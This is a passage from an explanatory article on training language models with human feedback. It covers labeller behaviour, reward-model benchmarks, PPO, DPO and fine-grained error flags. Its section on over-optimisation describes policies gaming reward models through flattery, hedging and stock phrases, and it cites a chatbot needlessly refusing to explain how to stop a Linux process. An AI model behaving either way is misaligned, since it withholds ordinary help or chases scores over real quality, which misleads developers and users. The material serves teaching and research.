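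The rule also predicts preferences between answers that nobody has compared. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the two gaps of 0.405 add to 0.81, so 69% should prefer A to C. This may be roughly right when the answers differ in one general quality. It is less plausible when A and B differ in tone and B and C differ in accuracy, because people may use a different standard for each pair.

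### Changing the labellers to fit the model

When labellers don't choose the way the algorithm assumes, a developer can change the assumption or try to change how labellers choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

The study's participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. Everyone learned these values in advance, but they could still compare two paths in different ways. A person can add up the points earned along each path, or judge how far each path departs from the best available decisions. The paper illustrates the difference with a lottery. Winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket may still have been a bad decision. If people judge decisions and the algorithm assumes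 they are adding up points, it can infer the wrong values from their choices.

The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one standard. They displayed the relevant number beside each path, taught people to calculate it, or changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Displaying the number or teaching people to calculate it brought their choices significantly closer to the intended standard. The new questions had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for the question about outcomes. When the team added chance events to the game, a question meant to encourage one standard significantly shifted people towards a different one. Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment that displayed the numbers, which had about 40.

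Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences, not their underlying values. That is believable in the game, because the researchers supplied the values and could check whether the algorithm recovered them. The algorithm usually recovered them more often after the intervention. In one exception, people taught to add up points made choices that fitted the assumed rule much better, but the reward learned from those choices led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in that rule. Whatever the cause, labels can fit a model better without being a better measure of what people value.

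Labellers who judge language models have no table of points to check their choices against, so it is harder to tell whether an instruction has made their labels more accurate or replaced their preferences with the developer's. Suppose a hurried labeller prefers answer B, then switches to answer A when the developer asks them to check a clinic's hours. They would presumably agree that they had wanted A all along, so the instruction has made the label more accurate. But if a labeller likes detailed explanations and the guidelines tell them to choose the shorter answer, the label records the developer's preference. A developer could test for this by asking labellers afterwards whether they would want the chosen answer for themselves.

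The evidence for language models is indirect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between these standards largely disappears when labellers judge a single answer, as they do in most RLHF, but they expect it to matter more for models that work through long tasks.

### How well reward models detect subtle errors

To test error detection, researchers need pairs where they already know which answer is wrong. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write correct answers to factual questions and then induced it to insert errors, which people checked. One answer correctly says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong version changes one word, replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model of the time scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

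Liu and colleagues wrote every answer in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. In the hardest comparisons, the wrong answer had the more attractive style. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model, ranked the correct answer higher in only 46.6% of these comparisons, slightly worse than guessing.

The next generation of reward models did far better on the same hard comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 93.5% accuracy for its best model, which has only 8 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 26 million selected comparisons, plus others whose labels they had reversed because their checks suggested the rejected answer was better.

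*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lowers the score from guessing to 25% by offering four answers, only one of them correct. For the factuality questions, the team told some models to make subtle errors. Two language models then judged each answer independently, and the team kept only the answers on which both models agreed.

| Judge | Correct on factuality |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, best version (2025) | 87.9% |
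| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with written guidance (2026) | 84.4% |

The DeepSeek results come from *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used a slightly smaller set of questions, so small differences in the table mean little. But guidance has a large effect. Yue and colleagues used 100 examples from each subject area to develop reusable instructions for comparing answers. When the model instead wrote new criteria for every question without seeing the answers, its accuracy fell to 65.0%. Such criteria can easily miss the one detail on which two answers differ.

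*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem with a reward model that first lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material, such as a wrong fact, or immaterial, such as length that the user didn't ask for. The model then writes criteria based on the material differences and judges the answers against them. In training, a correct verdict earns credit only to the extent that the differences and criteria match a checked list. The method scored 76.1% on RM-Bench. Chen and colleagues call their overall results state of the art, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, which had scored 96.0% on RM-Bench more than a year earlier.

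That 96.0% may overstate the model's ability. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) gave questions from seven benchmarks to 114 models and looked for questions where stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the official answer. They flagged 10% of RewardBench 2's factuality questions and 32% of RM-Bench's hard chat questions. An AI judge found about 81% of the flagged questions across all seven benchmarks to be wrong or debatable. One official "better" answer included the claim that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

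An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model agreed with flagged labels on preference tests 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar reward models. Its training data may have included the test questions or very similar data. Land and Bikel, who could not inspect that data, treat the result as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Because some test labels are wrong, a judge that always identified the correct answer might score only about 90% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, so Skywork's 93.5% is not clearly better than 90%.

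A reward model's accuracy on short answers is also a poor guide to its accuracy on longer work. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested reward models on records of AI agents carrying out tasks with software tools. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model that had scored 92.8% on RM-Bench averaged 65.9% on these records. Accuracy across the models dropped sharply on records longer than about 32,000 tokens, where several did worse than chance. The models often favoured agents that used unnecessary tools or retried a failed step when the retry could not work, a bias similar to favouring long, confident answers.

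A high test score doesn't guarantee a good result in training either. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Those with test scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies, while some high scorers did much worse because they came from a different base model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

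## How the reward changes the model's behaviour

A reward model only scores text, so a further stage of training has to turn its scores into changes in what the policy writes.

### One round of training

Each round of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started with a customer's prompt, drawn at random. Suppose it is the request to summarise the clinic's note:

1. The policy writes an answer, one token at a time.
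2. The reward model reads the prompt and the finished answer and returns a single score.
3. The training program subtracts a KL penalty, which is larger if the policy is now much more likely to write this answer than the starting model was.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with good totals more likely and answers with poor totals less likely.

Over many rounds, the aim is to make the average of this quantity as high as possible:

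r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The policy writes that answer with probability π(y|x), and the starting model with probability π₀(y|x). The weight β (beta) sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model. If the policy's chance of writing answer B has risen from 50% to 80%, the logarithm is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.047. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero only when each answer has the same probability under both.

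The penalty is largest for text that the starting model would almost never have written. Lambert's example is a policy that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them a high score. Such an answer needs a very high score to outweigh its penalty.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, the algorithm needs to know whether an answer scored better than expected, and the difference is the answer's advantage. In one simple method, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the average of the others. The table applies this to the four clinic answers, with invented scores in the order that the hurried labeller preferred:

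| Answer | Score | Advantage among all four | Advantage once D is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 0 | +0.97 | −0.05 |
| B: friendly, wrong about Saturday | 0.4 | +1.50 | +0.55 |
| C: correct, leaves out Sunday | −0.3 | +0.57 | −0.50 |
| D: off topic | −3 | −3.03 | – |

While the policy still writes off-topic answers, training makes the correct answer A more likely. Once the policy stops writing them, A scores slightly below the average of the other answers, and training starts to make A less likely and B more likely. The policy can therefore improve at first and then get worse, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

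This method also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so B's high score reinforces "9 every day" as much as "Good news!".

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, estimates advantages token by token. It uses an additional model, called a value function, to predict the final reward from each point in an answer. This makes learning steadier, but it doesn't help correct the clinic's hours if the reward model missed the error, because the value function learns from the same rewards.

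PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that, without a constraint, the algorithm would make excessively large updates. For each token, PPO calculates ρ (rho), the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. It then maximises:

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ) × advantage)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small number. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10%. The formula gives no extra benefit for raising that probability above 12% if the token's advantage is positive, or for lowering it below 8% if the advantage is negative. If an update has moved a token's probability the wrong way, taking the minimum leaves the full correction in place.

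Clipping limits how far each step moves the policy from a recent version, but many small steps could still add up to a large change. The KL penalty discourages drift from the original model.

### The ideal solution

There is an exact formula for the policy that maximises the objective:

new probability = old probability × exp(r ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here, exp is the exponential function, and Z is the sum of old probability × exp(r ÷ β) over every possible answer to the prompt. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one.

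Lambert derives this by rearranging the objective. If π* stands for the probability given by the formula, then:

r − β × ln(π ÷ π₀) = β × ln Z − β × ln(π ÷ π*)

Z depends only on the starting model and the scores, so the policy can't change it. Averaged over the policy's answers, the last term is β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero and the policy matches π*.

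Nobody can calculate Z for a real prompt, because that would mean scoring every text the model could write. PPO moves towards the solution by sampling some of those texts instead.

### From 60% to 98%

In the clinic example, 60 of 100 labellers did not notice the wrong Saturday hours and preferred B, so the reward model scored B 0.405 higher than A. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model writes each half the time. If A's score is set to zero, the formula multiplies A's probability by exp(0), which is 1, and B's by exp(0.405 ÷ β).

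At β = 1, B's multiplier is 1.5, so the ratio of B to A is 1.5 to 1. The policy therefore writes B 60% of the time, matching the labellers' split. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(4.05), or about 57.7, and the policy writes B about 98% of the time.

Raising B's share of answers from 60% to 98% increases the average score by about 0.155. At β = 1, the extra KL penalty is about 0.59, which outweighs that gain. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only about 0.059, so the change is worthwhile.

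More generally, when the two answers start out equally likely, the ideal policy takes the labellers' odds and raises them to the power 1 ÷ β:

| Labellers who choose B | B's share at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

A modest majority among labellers can thus become nearly uniform behaviour. This helps if the majority has noticed the error, because the model would then give the correct answer 98% of the time. But if the majority has missed it, nearly every patient gets the wrong hours, even though 40% of the labellers chose the right ones. The same applies to matters of taste. If 60% of people like short answers, a policy trained at β = 0.1 may almost never write the long answers that the other 40% prefer.

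The ideal policy also depends on the starting model. If the starting model had written B only 1% of the time, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would write B about 37% of the time. The ideal policy would never write an answer that the starting model had no chance of writing.

A real model chooses among very many answers, its reward model fits the labels imperfectly, and training usually stops before it reaches the ideal solution. The 98% therefore illustrates the direction and possible size of the effect and is not a forecast for any particular product. The value of β means little without the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β.

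### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reverses the formula for the ideal policy. If scores determine the best probabilities, then a policy's probabilities also reveal the scores for which it would be the best policy:

r = β × ln(π ÷ π₀) + β × ln Z

The Bradley–Terry rule needs only the gap between two answers' scores. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, so the part that nobody can calculate cancels out. Putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss gives the loss for DPO:

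loss = −ln σ(β × ln(π(chosen) ÷ π₀(chosen)) − β × ln(π(rejected) ÷ π₀(rejected)))

The developer can now train the policy directly on the labellers' comparisons, without having it write new answers during training. In the clinic example, the DPO loss over 100 labels is lowest when the gap inside σ is 0.405, which again gives B 98% of the probability at β = 0.1.

Real datasets often have just one label per pair, and the DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall even when both answers become less likely. If the chosen answer's probability drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected answer's drops from 10% to 1%, the loss improves, but the lost probability goes to answers that no labeller compared. Lambert describes this as a recurring pattern in DPO, with effects that researchers do not yet understand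 well.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that its method, DPO, did as well as or better than existing ones, including PPO, with almost no tuning. However, Lambert interprets several later comparisons as showing that DPO and its variants perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, possibly because they learn from old answers or from other models' answers. Developers still use DPO widely because it is simple, and Lambert thinks the choice of data matters far more than the choice between such algorithms.

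### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This is easy to set up, but every request takes more computation. In rejection sampling, a related method, the developer generates the extra answers during training instead, often 10 to 30 per prompt, and fine-tunes the policy to imitate the high-scoring ones.

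Best-of-n can exaggerate a small majority even more than a low β does. If A and B are equally likely and B scores higher, the user gets A only when all n answers are A. The user gets B 75% of the time with two samples, 94% with four and 98% with six. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the result would be the same if 51% of labellers had preferred B.

### What InstructGPT achieved

Ouyang and colleagues compared the finished models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Both models have 175 billion parameters. When GPT-3 also received a prefix designed to make it follow instructions, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3.

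These comparisons measure the effect of the whole process, including the example answers that labellers wrote. The effect of the rankings is clearer when InstructGPT is compared with a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate those examples. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers about 73% of the time, so training on the rankings made a large difference of its own.

The team also measured how often the models invented details in closed-domain tasks, such as summaries, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. The rate fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. B's false claim about Saturday in the clinic summary would count as an invented detail. But labellers did the counting, so the 21% leaves out anything they missed. The comparison with GPT-3 also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rankings.

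InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, although the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced these losses by also training the model to predict ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning, and labellers liked the resulting answers about as much as before.

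### When higher scores mean worse answers

The reward model imperfectly approximates people's judgement, and its faults matter more the harder a developer optimises for its scores. At first, higher scores usually mean better answers. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

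Measuring the effects of overoptimising a reward model would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised policies for the smaller models' scores and used the large model to score the results.

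The true score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fitted the results:

- **Best-of-n:** true score = d × (a − b × d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** true score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and b describes how strongly it later does harm. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = a ÷ 2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from tests with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

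Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, though its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

Part of the problem is random error. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model has overrated it, and picking the top scorers selects for both. Under simple assumptions about that error, the answers would still improve, but not as much as their scores. Gao and colleagues think the decline in quality comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops being useful.

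In these experiments, the KL penalty gave less protection than intended. It worked like stopping training early, and at any given distance from the starting model the true score was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, and Lambert's textbook says that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance. Either way, a penalty on distance doesn't distinguish between changes that improve an answer and changes that only raise its score.

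Collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers addresses the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, and training a new reward model for each, would add b × d × ln k to the final true score. The calculation assumes that every round behaves like the first, which they did not test.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but too much optimisation can still make the model's answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing this decline in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judged answer quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

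Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of labellers. They tested both best-of-n and an approximation of the ideal exp(r ÷ β) solution. The best true score achievable with each reward model grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so adding more data brought diminishing gains.

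Such a curve grows very slowly. Half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons arrives by about 10,000. After 300,000, a developer would need nearly 15 million comparisons to match the gain made between 10,000 and 300,000. The exact curve is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well, but both curves imply sharply diminishing returns. The study's theory also suggests that developers can let the policy move further from its starting point as they collect more comparisons.

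Aouad and colleagues repeated the tests with about a third of the labels reversed at random and found the same trend. This is somewhat reassuring about occasional slips, but not about errors that most labellers miss.

Neither study would count the clinic's wrong hours as over-optimisation, because both treat the labelling model's preferences as correct by definition and measure only how badly a smaller reward model copies them. In the clinic example, the reward model copies the labellers perfectly, but the labellers are wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this additional gap between what labels reward and what people actually want, and say their experiments leave it out. A developer who watched only for a fall in labellers' approval would see no warning as B became dominant.

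Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also found evidence of over-optimisation with real labels, in a test that Lambert reproduces. They trained two reward models on separate halves of their human comparisons and used one to train a policy. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. Lambert lists stock phrases, hedging, excessive apologies and flattery among the signs of over-optimisation in early chatbots.

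RLHF can also contribute to needless refusals. In 2023, a Llama 2 chat model asked how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program) replied that it could not help to harm Linux processes or any other living being. Lambert cautions against blaming RLHF alone for such answers, since developers also shaped them through the training data they chose and the standing instructions they gave the model.

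### Where human comparisons stand now

People supplied both the example answers and the rankings for InstructGPT. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, shows how quickly this changed. By Lambert's account, its developers used about a million example answers, mostly written by other models, and then about a million comparisons, with AI models doing much of the judging. They finished with reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check.

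DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, was trained mainly with automatic checks. Its developers ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the results stopped improving, then used rejection sampling to build a set of about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them general requests. In the last stage, they added reward models trained on preferences to refine the model's general behaviour, alongside more problems that could be checked automatically.

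Some developers now train separate specialist models in areas such as coding, then teach a single model to match all of them. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Many developers also switch off the KL penalty when training on problems with checkable answers. This makes some sense, because a program that checks a sum is just as reliable when the working looks unfamiliar.

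For requests without a checkable answer, there are now much cheaper alternatives to human comparisons. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Some comparisons need no judge. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the developers took the chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, reasoning that the gap in quality is what matters.

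Written principles have also replaced part of the labellers' work. Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, a document of principles that an AI model applies when it compares answers. OpenAI trained o1, an early reasoning model, to refer to written safety policies. For requests such as scientific explanations, developers also use rubrics, lists of criteria for a particular prompt, and have a model score each answer against them. A rubric for the clinic summary might include "gives the correct Saturday opening time", which would make B's error much harder to overlook.

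Developers still use human comparisons. NVIDIA has combined them with AI feedback in several recent models, and contractors on Project Lily were rating ChatGPT's answers in 2026. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. This understates human bias on subtle errors, since most labellers may miss the same one.

The leading laboratories still do not disclose how much they use each of these methods. Lambert notes that companies widely regard their human data as a competitive advantage, which gives them a reason for secrecy. No one has publicly tested whether human comparisons give developers finer control over a product's behaviour than AI feedback does, although Lambert mentions this as one possible reason companies still pay for human comparisons.

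## How labellers flag errors that are easy to miss

A ranking shows that one answer is better than another, but not which part of the worse answer is at fault or why. Suppose a careful labeller ranks the clinic's correct summary, answer A, above the friendly answer B. The developer can't tell whether the labeller objected to B's greeting, its length or its wrong Saturday time unless the labeller also flags the problem.

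Labellers can flag the mistake in the clinic's answer B, the friendly summary with the wrong Saturday time, in several ways:

| Type of flag | What the labeller records about answer B | One way to train on it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no box | "Contains incorrect information": yes | Train a model to predict the box, and lower the reward when it predicts "yes" |
| Broken rule | "Do not contradict the source": broken | Train a model to judge whether an answer breaks a given rule |
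| Written critique | "The clinic opens at 10 on Saturdays, not 9." | Train a model to write critiques |
| Corrected answer | B with the Saturday time changed to 10 | Treat it as a comparison that the corrected version wins |
| Marked text | "9 every day", with the error type "false" | Lower the reward for that part of the answer |

Lambert notes that marked text and written feedback give a richer signal than comparisons, but they are more complicated to collect and developers have explored them less.

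### Yes-or-no boxes

OpenAI's published list for InstructGPT has 11 yes-or-no questions, including whether an answer invents facts, fails to follow the task or gives harmful advice. Answering a question can take minutes if the labeller has to look something up.

OpenAI used these flags to evaluate its models, while the reward model learned only from the rankings. If a labeller ticked the box for invented facts on answer B but still ranked B first for its warmth, the reward model learned only that the labeller preferred B.

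NVIDIA's labellers answered seven such questions for HelpSteer3-Preference, including "contains incorrect information" and "key information is missing". NVIDIA left their answers out of the public dataset. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) later used some of these answers in *RLBFF* to test whether reward models can judge one named quality at a time. They kept only the flags on which all three labellers agreed, to avoid mistaken labels. This makes the test more reliable, but it leaves out every error that only one or two labellers noticed.

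A tick box also doesn't show where the error is. If a labeller ticks "incorrect information" on an answer of several thousand words, the developer has to search for the mistake.

### Sparrow's broken rules

Sparrow was a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web and show the passage it based its answer on. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues gave it 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Each labeller received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then reported whether it had.

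The team used these reports to train a rule reward model, which estimates the chance that the chatbot broke a given rule in a conversation. During reinforcement learning, it averaged these estimates across the rules and combined the result with the score from an ordinary preference model. When labellers tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time.

Specific rules also made labellers more consistent. In a separate test, labellers judged 1,078 conversations against both specific rules and a general rule forbidding harmful statements. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one.

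The rule also affected what labellers looked for. Labellers trying to provoke any kind of harm rarely thought of financial advice, even though their instructions listed it. But at least 19 of their conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered. A developer who relies on a list of named faults therefore also needs a general question to catch the rest.

Checking many rules takes a lot of labour. To avoid fatigue, each labeller in this test judged at most five rules per conversation. With that limit, checking one conversation against all 23 rules would take five people, or ten if two people judged each rule.

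Flags and preferences can also conflict. Many of the people who chose between Sparrow's answers had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly preferred answers that broke them. Glaese and colleagues suggest this is one reason Sparrow did not improve on some rules, including those against medical advice and stereotypes.

### HelpSteer3's critiques and edits

A labeller can use a written critique to describe a fault that nobody thought to put on a checklist. Labellers for HelpSteer3-Preference were asked to justify each choice between two answers in 10 to 50 words. For a companion dataset described in *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected critiques of 50 to 250 words on each of 81,642 answers. Typing one at 40 words a minute would take about one to six minutes, on top of the time spent reading and checking.

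Labellers saw two answers in turn and could revise both critiques before submitting them, which discouraged them from being too harsh about minor faults.

Separate editors then used the critiques to rewrite 14,461 answers. At first, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they personally disliked. These bad edits shortened answers by about 122 characters on average, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. NVIDIA had editors redo the work, then used the bad edits as the rejected answers in new comparisons.

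NVIDIA trained one model to write critiques and another to revise answers in response. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critique named a clear fault. The company stopped this with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had learned to prefer good edits over both bad edits and unchanged copies. In a small test of the most heavily optimised version of the system, people preferred the revised answer on 16 prompts and the original on seven, and rated them about the same on 21. Better factual accuracy was one of the main reasons for the improvement.

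NVIDIA kept only the three critiques whose overall ratings agreed most closely, because labellers who disagreed with the others were usually wrong. As with its comparisons, this filtering can discard the work of the one labeller who noticed a subtle error.

A developer can also turn critiques into yes-or-no flags. For *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues had a language model extract judgements such as "accuracy of information: no" from the HelpSteer3 critiques and quote the words supporting each one. Three people checked a sample of 126 judgements, and the majority agreed with the model on 88.9% of them. The team then kept a judgement only if the other labellers had commented on a similar quality, which reduced the set from 1.2 million to about 100,000. Reward models trained on the remaining judgements could outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on matched data.

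### A separate reward for each part of an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had labellers mark the faulty text itself. A small language model answered factual questions using Wikipedia passages, which the labellers could also read. They marked three kinds of fault:

- text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent
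- facts that the passages contradicted or did not support
- information missing from the answer as a whole

Labellers marked as few words as possible. If a statement was false, they also identified the sentence in the passages that contradicted it. If something was missing, they identified the sentences that the answer should have used. They then corrected the answer.

Two people independently marked each of 300 answers. They often marked different words, but they agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, 83% on whether a clause was irrelevant, and 85% on whether an answer was complete. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because 75% of answers were incomplete, and two people who guessed "incomplete" that often would agree 62.5% of the time.

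Because agreement on exact words was low, Wu and colleagues judged relevance clause by clause, facts sentence by sentence and completeness over the whole answer. They trained a separate reward model for each. The relevance and factuality models give +1 to a segment they consider free of the fault and −1 to one they consider faulty, while the completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. The total reward is:

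w₁ × (sum of relevance scores) + w₂ × (sum of factuality scores) + w₃ × completeness − KL penalty

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each quality matters. In the main experiment they were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

If the relevance and factuality models judged the clinic's answer B correctly, they would score it like this:

| Part of answer B | Relevance | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| "Good news!" | −1 | +1 |
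| "The clinic opens its doors at 9 every day except Sunday," | +1 | −1 for the whole sentence |
| "and the team looks forward to seeing you." | −1 | (same sentence) |

Answer B would get 0.3 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.3 before completeness and the KL penalty. Answer A, the correct summary, has two relevant sentences without errors, so it would get 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.6.

B's greeting contains no false claim, so its +1 for factuality cancels the −1 for the wrong hours in the total. But each reward arrives at the end of its own segment, and PPO evaluates a word by the rewards that come after it. The words "9 every day" come after the greeting's +1, so the −1 counts towards them and the +1 does not. The correction is somewhat imprecise because the −1 also applies to the harmless words about the team.

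### Did marking the errors help?

Labellers compared the resulting model with one trained on ordinary preferences, using 200 test questions. The model trained on marked errors made fewer errors of all three kinds. Its answers were more complete on 19.5% of questions and less complete on 9.5%, with the rest tied.

The overall preference was much closer. On 30.5% of questions, labellers preferred the answer from the model trained on marked errors. They preferred the other answer on 24.5% and called the remaining 45% ties. The gap, 61 wins to 49, could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that training on flags reduces the faults people mark than that people prefer the resulting answers.

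The model trained on preferences may also have been a weak baseline. Its reward model was trained on 14,981 comparisons but predicted only 57.2% of new ones correctly, while the completeness model predicted 70.9% of its own correctly. Wu and colleagues think that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous than looking for one kind of fault. A better preference model might still have narrowed the gap.

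Labellers took about six minutes either to mark and correct one answer to a question or to compare four, and about 15 minutes to write an answer from scratch. Marking and correcting therefore took about four times as long per answer as comparing, but it gave more detailed information about each one.

A second experiment tested more cleanly whether knowing where a fault is helps training. GPT-2, an older language model, was trained to write less toxic text, with an automatic toxicity detector supplying the reward. When the detector scored only the finished text, training reduced average toxicity, measured on the worst of four samples, from 0.192 to 0.130. When it scored the text after every sentence, toxicity fell to 0.081. No labeller marked any errors, but both methods used the same detector, so the further reduction probably came from locating the toxic text.

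The choice of error types matters too. When the team trained without the factuality reward model, the share of sentences judged free of factual errors fell from 82.5% to 64.0%. The resulting model gave short, direct answers without using the passages, and made more things up.

### Turning disliked text into comparisons

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used text that labellers had marked to create new comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, wrote pairs of answers to demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Four labellers highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked their reasons and chose the better answer. Reasons for disliking text included that it was factually wrong, misrepresented the source or was too wordy.

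The labellers marked 1,303 disliked passages in 277 answers, or 4.7 per answer, but only 145 passages they liked. Llama then rewrote each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time from beginning to end. Each new version counted as the winner in a comparison with the previous one.

For answer B, a labeller might mark "Good news!" as unnecessary and "9 every day except Sunday" as factually wrong. The first revision would remove the greeting and the second would correct the hours, giving two comparisons:

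1. B loses to the version without the greeting.
2. The version without the greeting loses to the version that also has the correct hours.

The texts in the second comparison differ only in the opening hours, so the model is much more likely to learn what was wrong.

The full process took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for simply choosing between them, and gave the developer about ten comparisons instead of one. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference in time is so small because labellers already have to read both answers carefully and think about their reasons before choosing.

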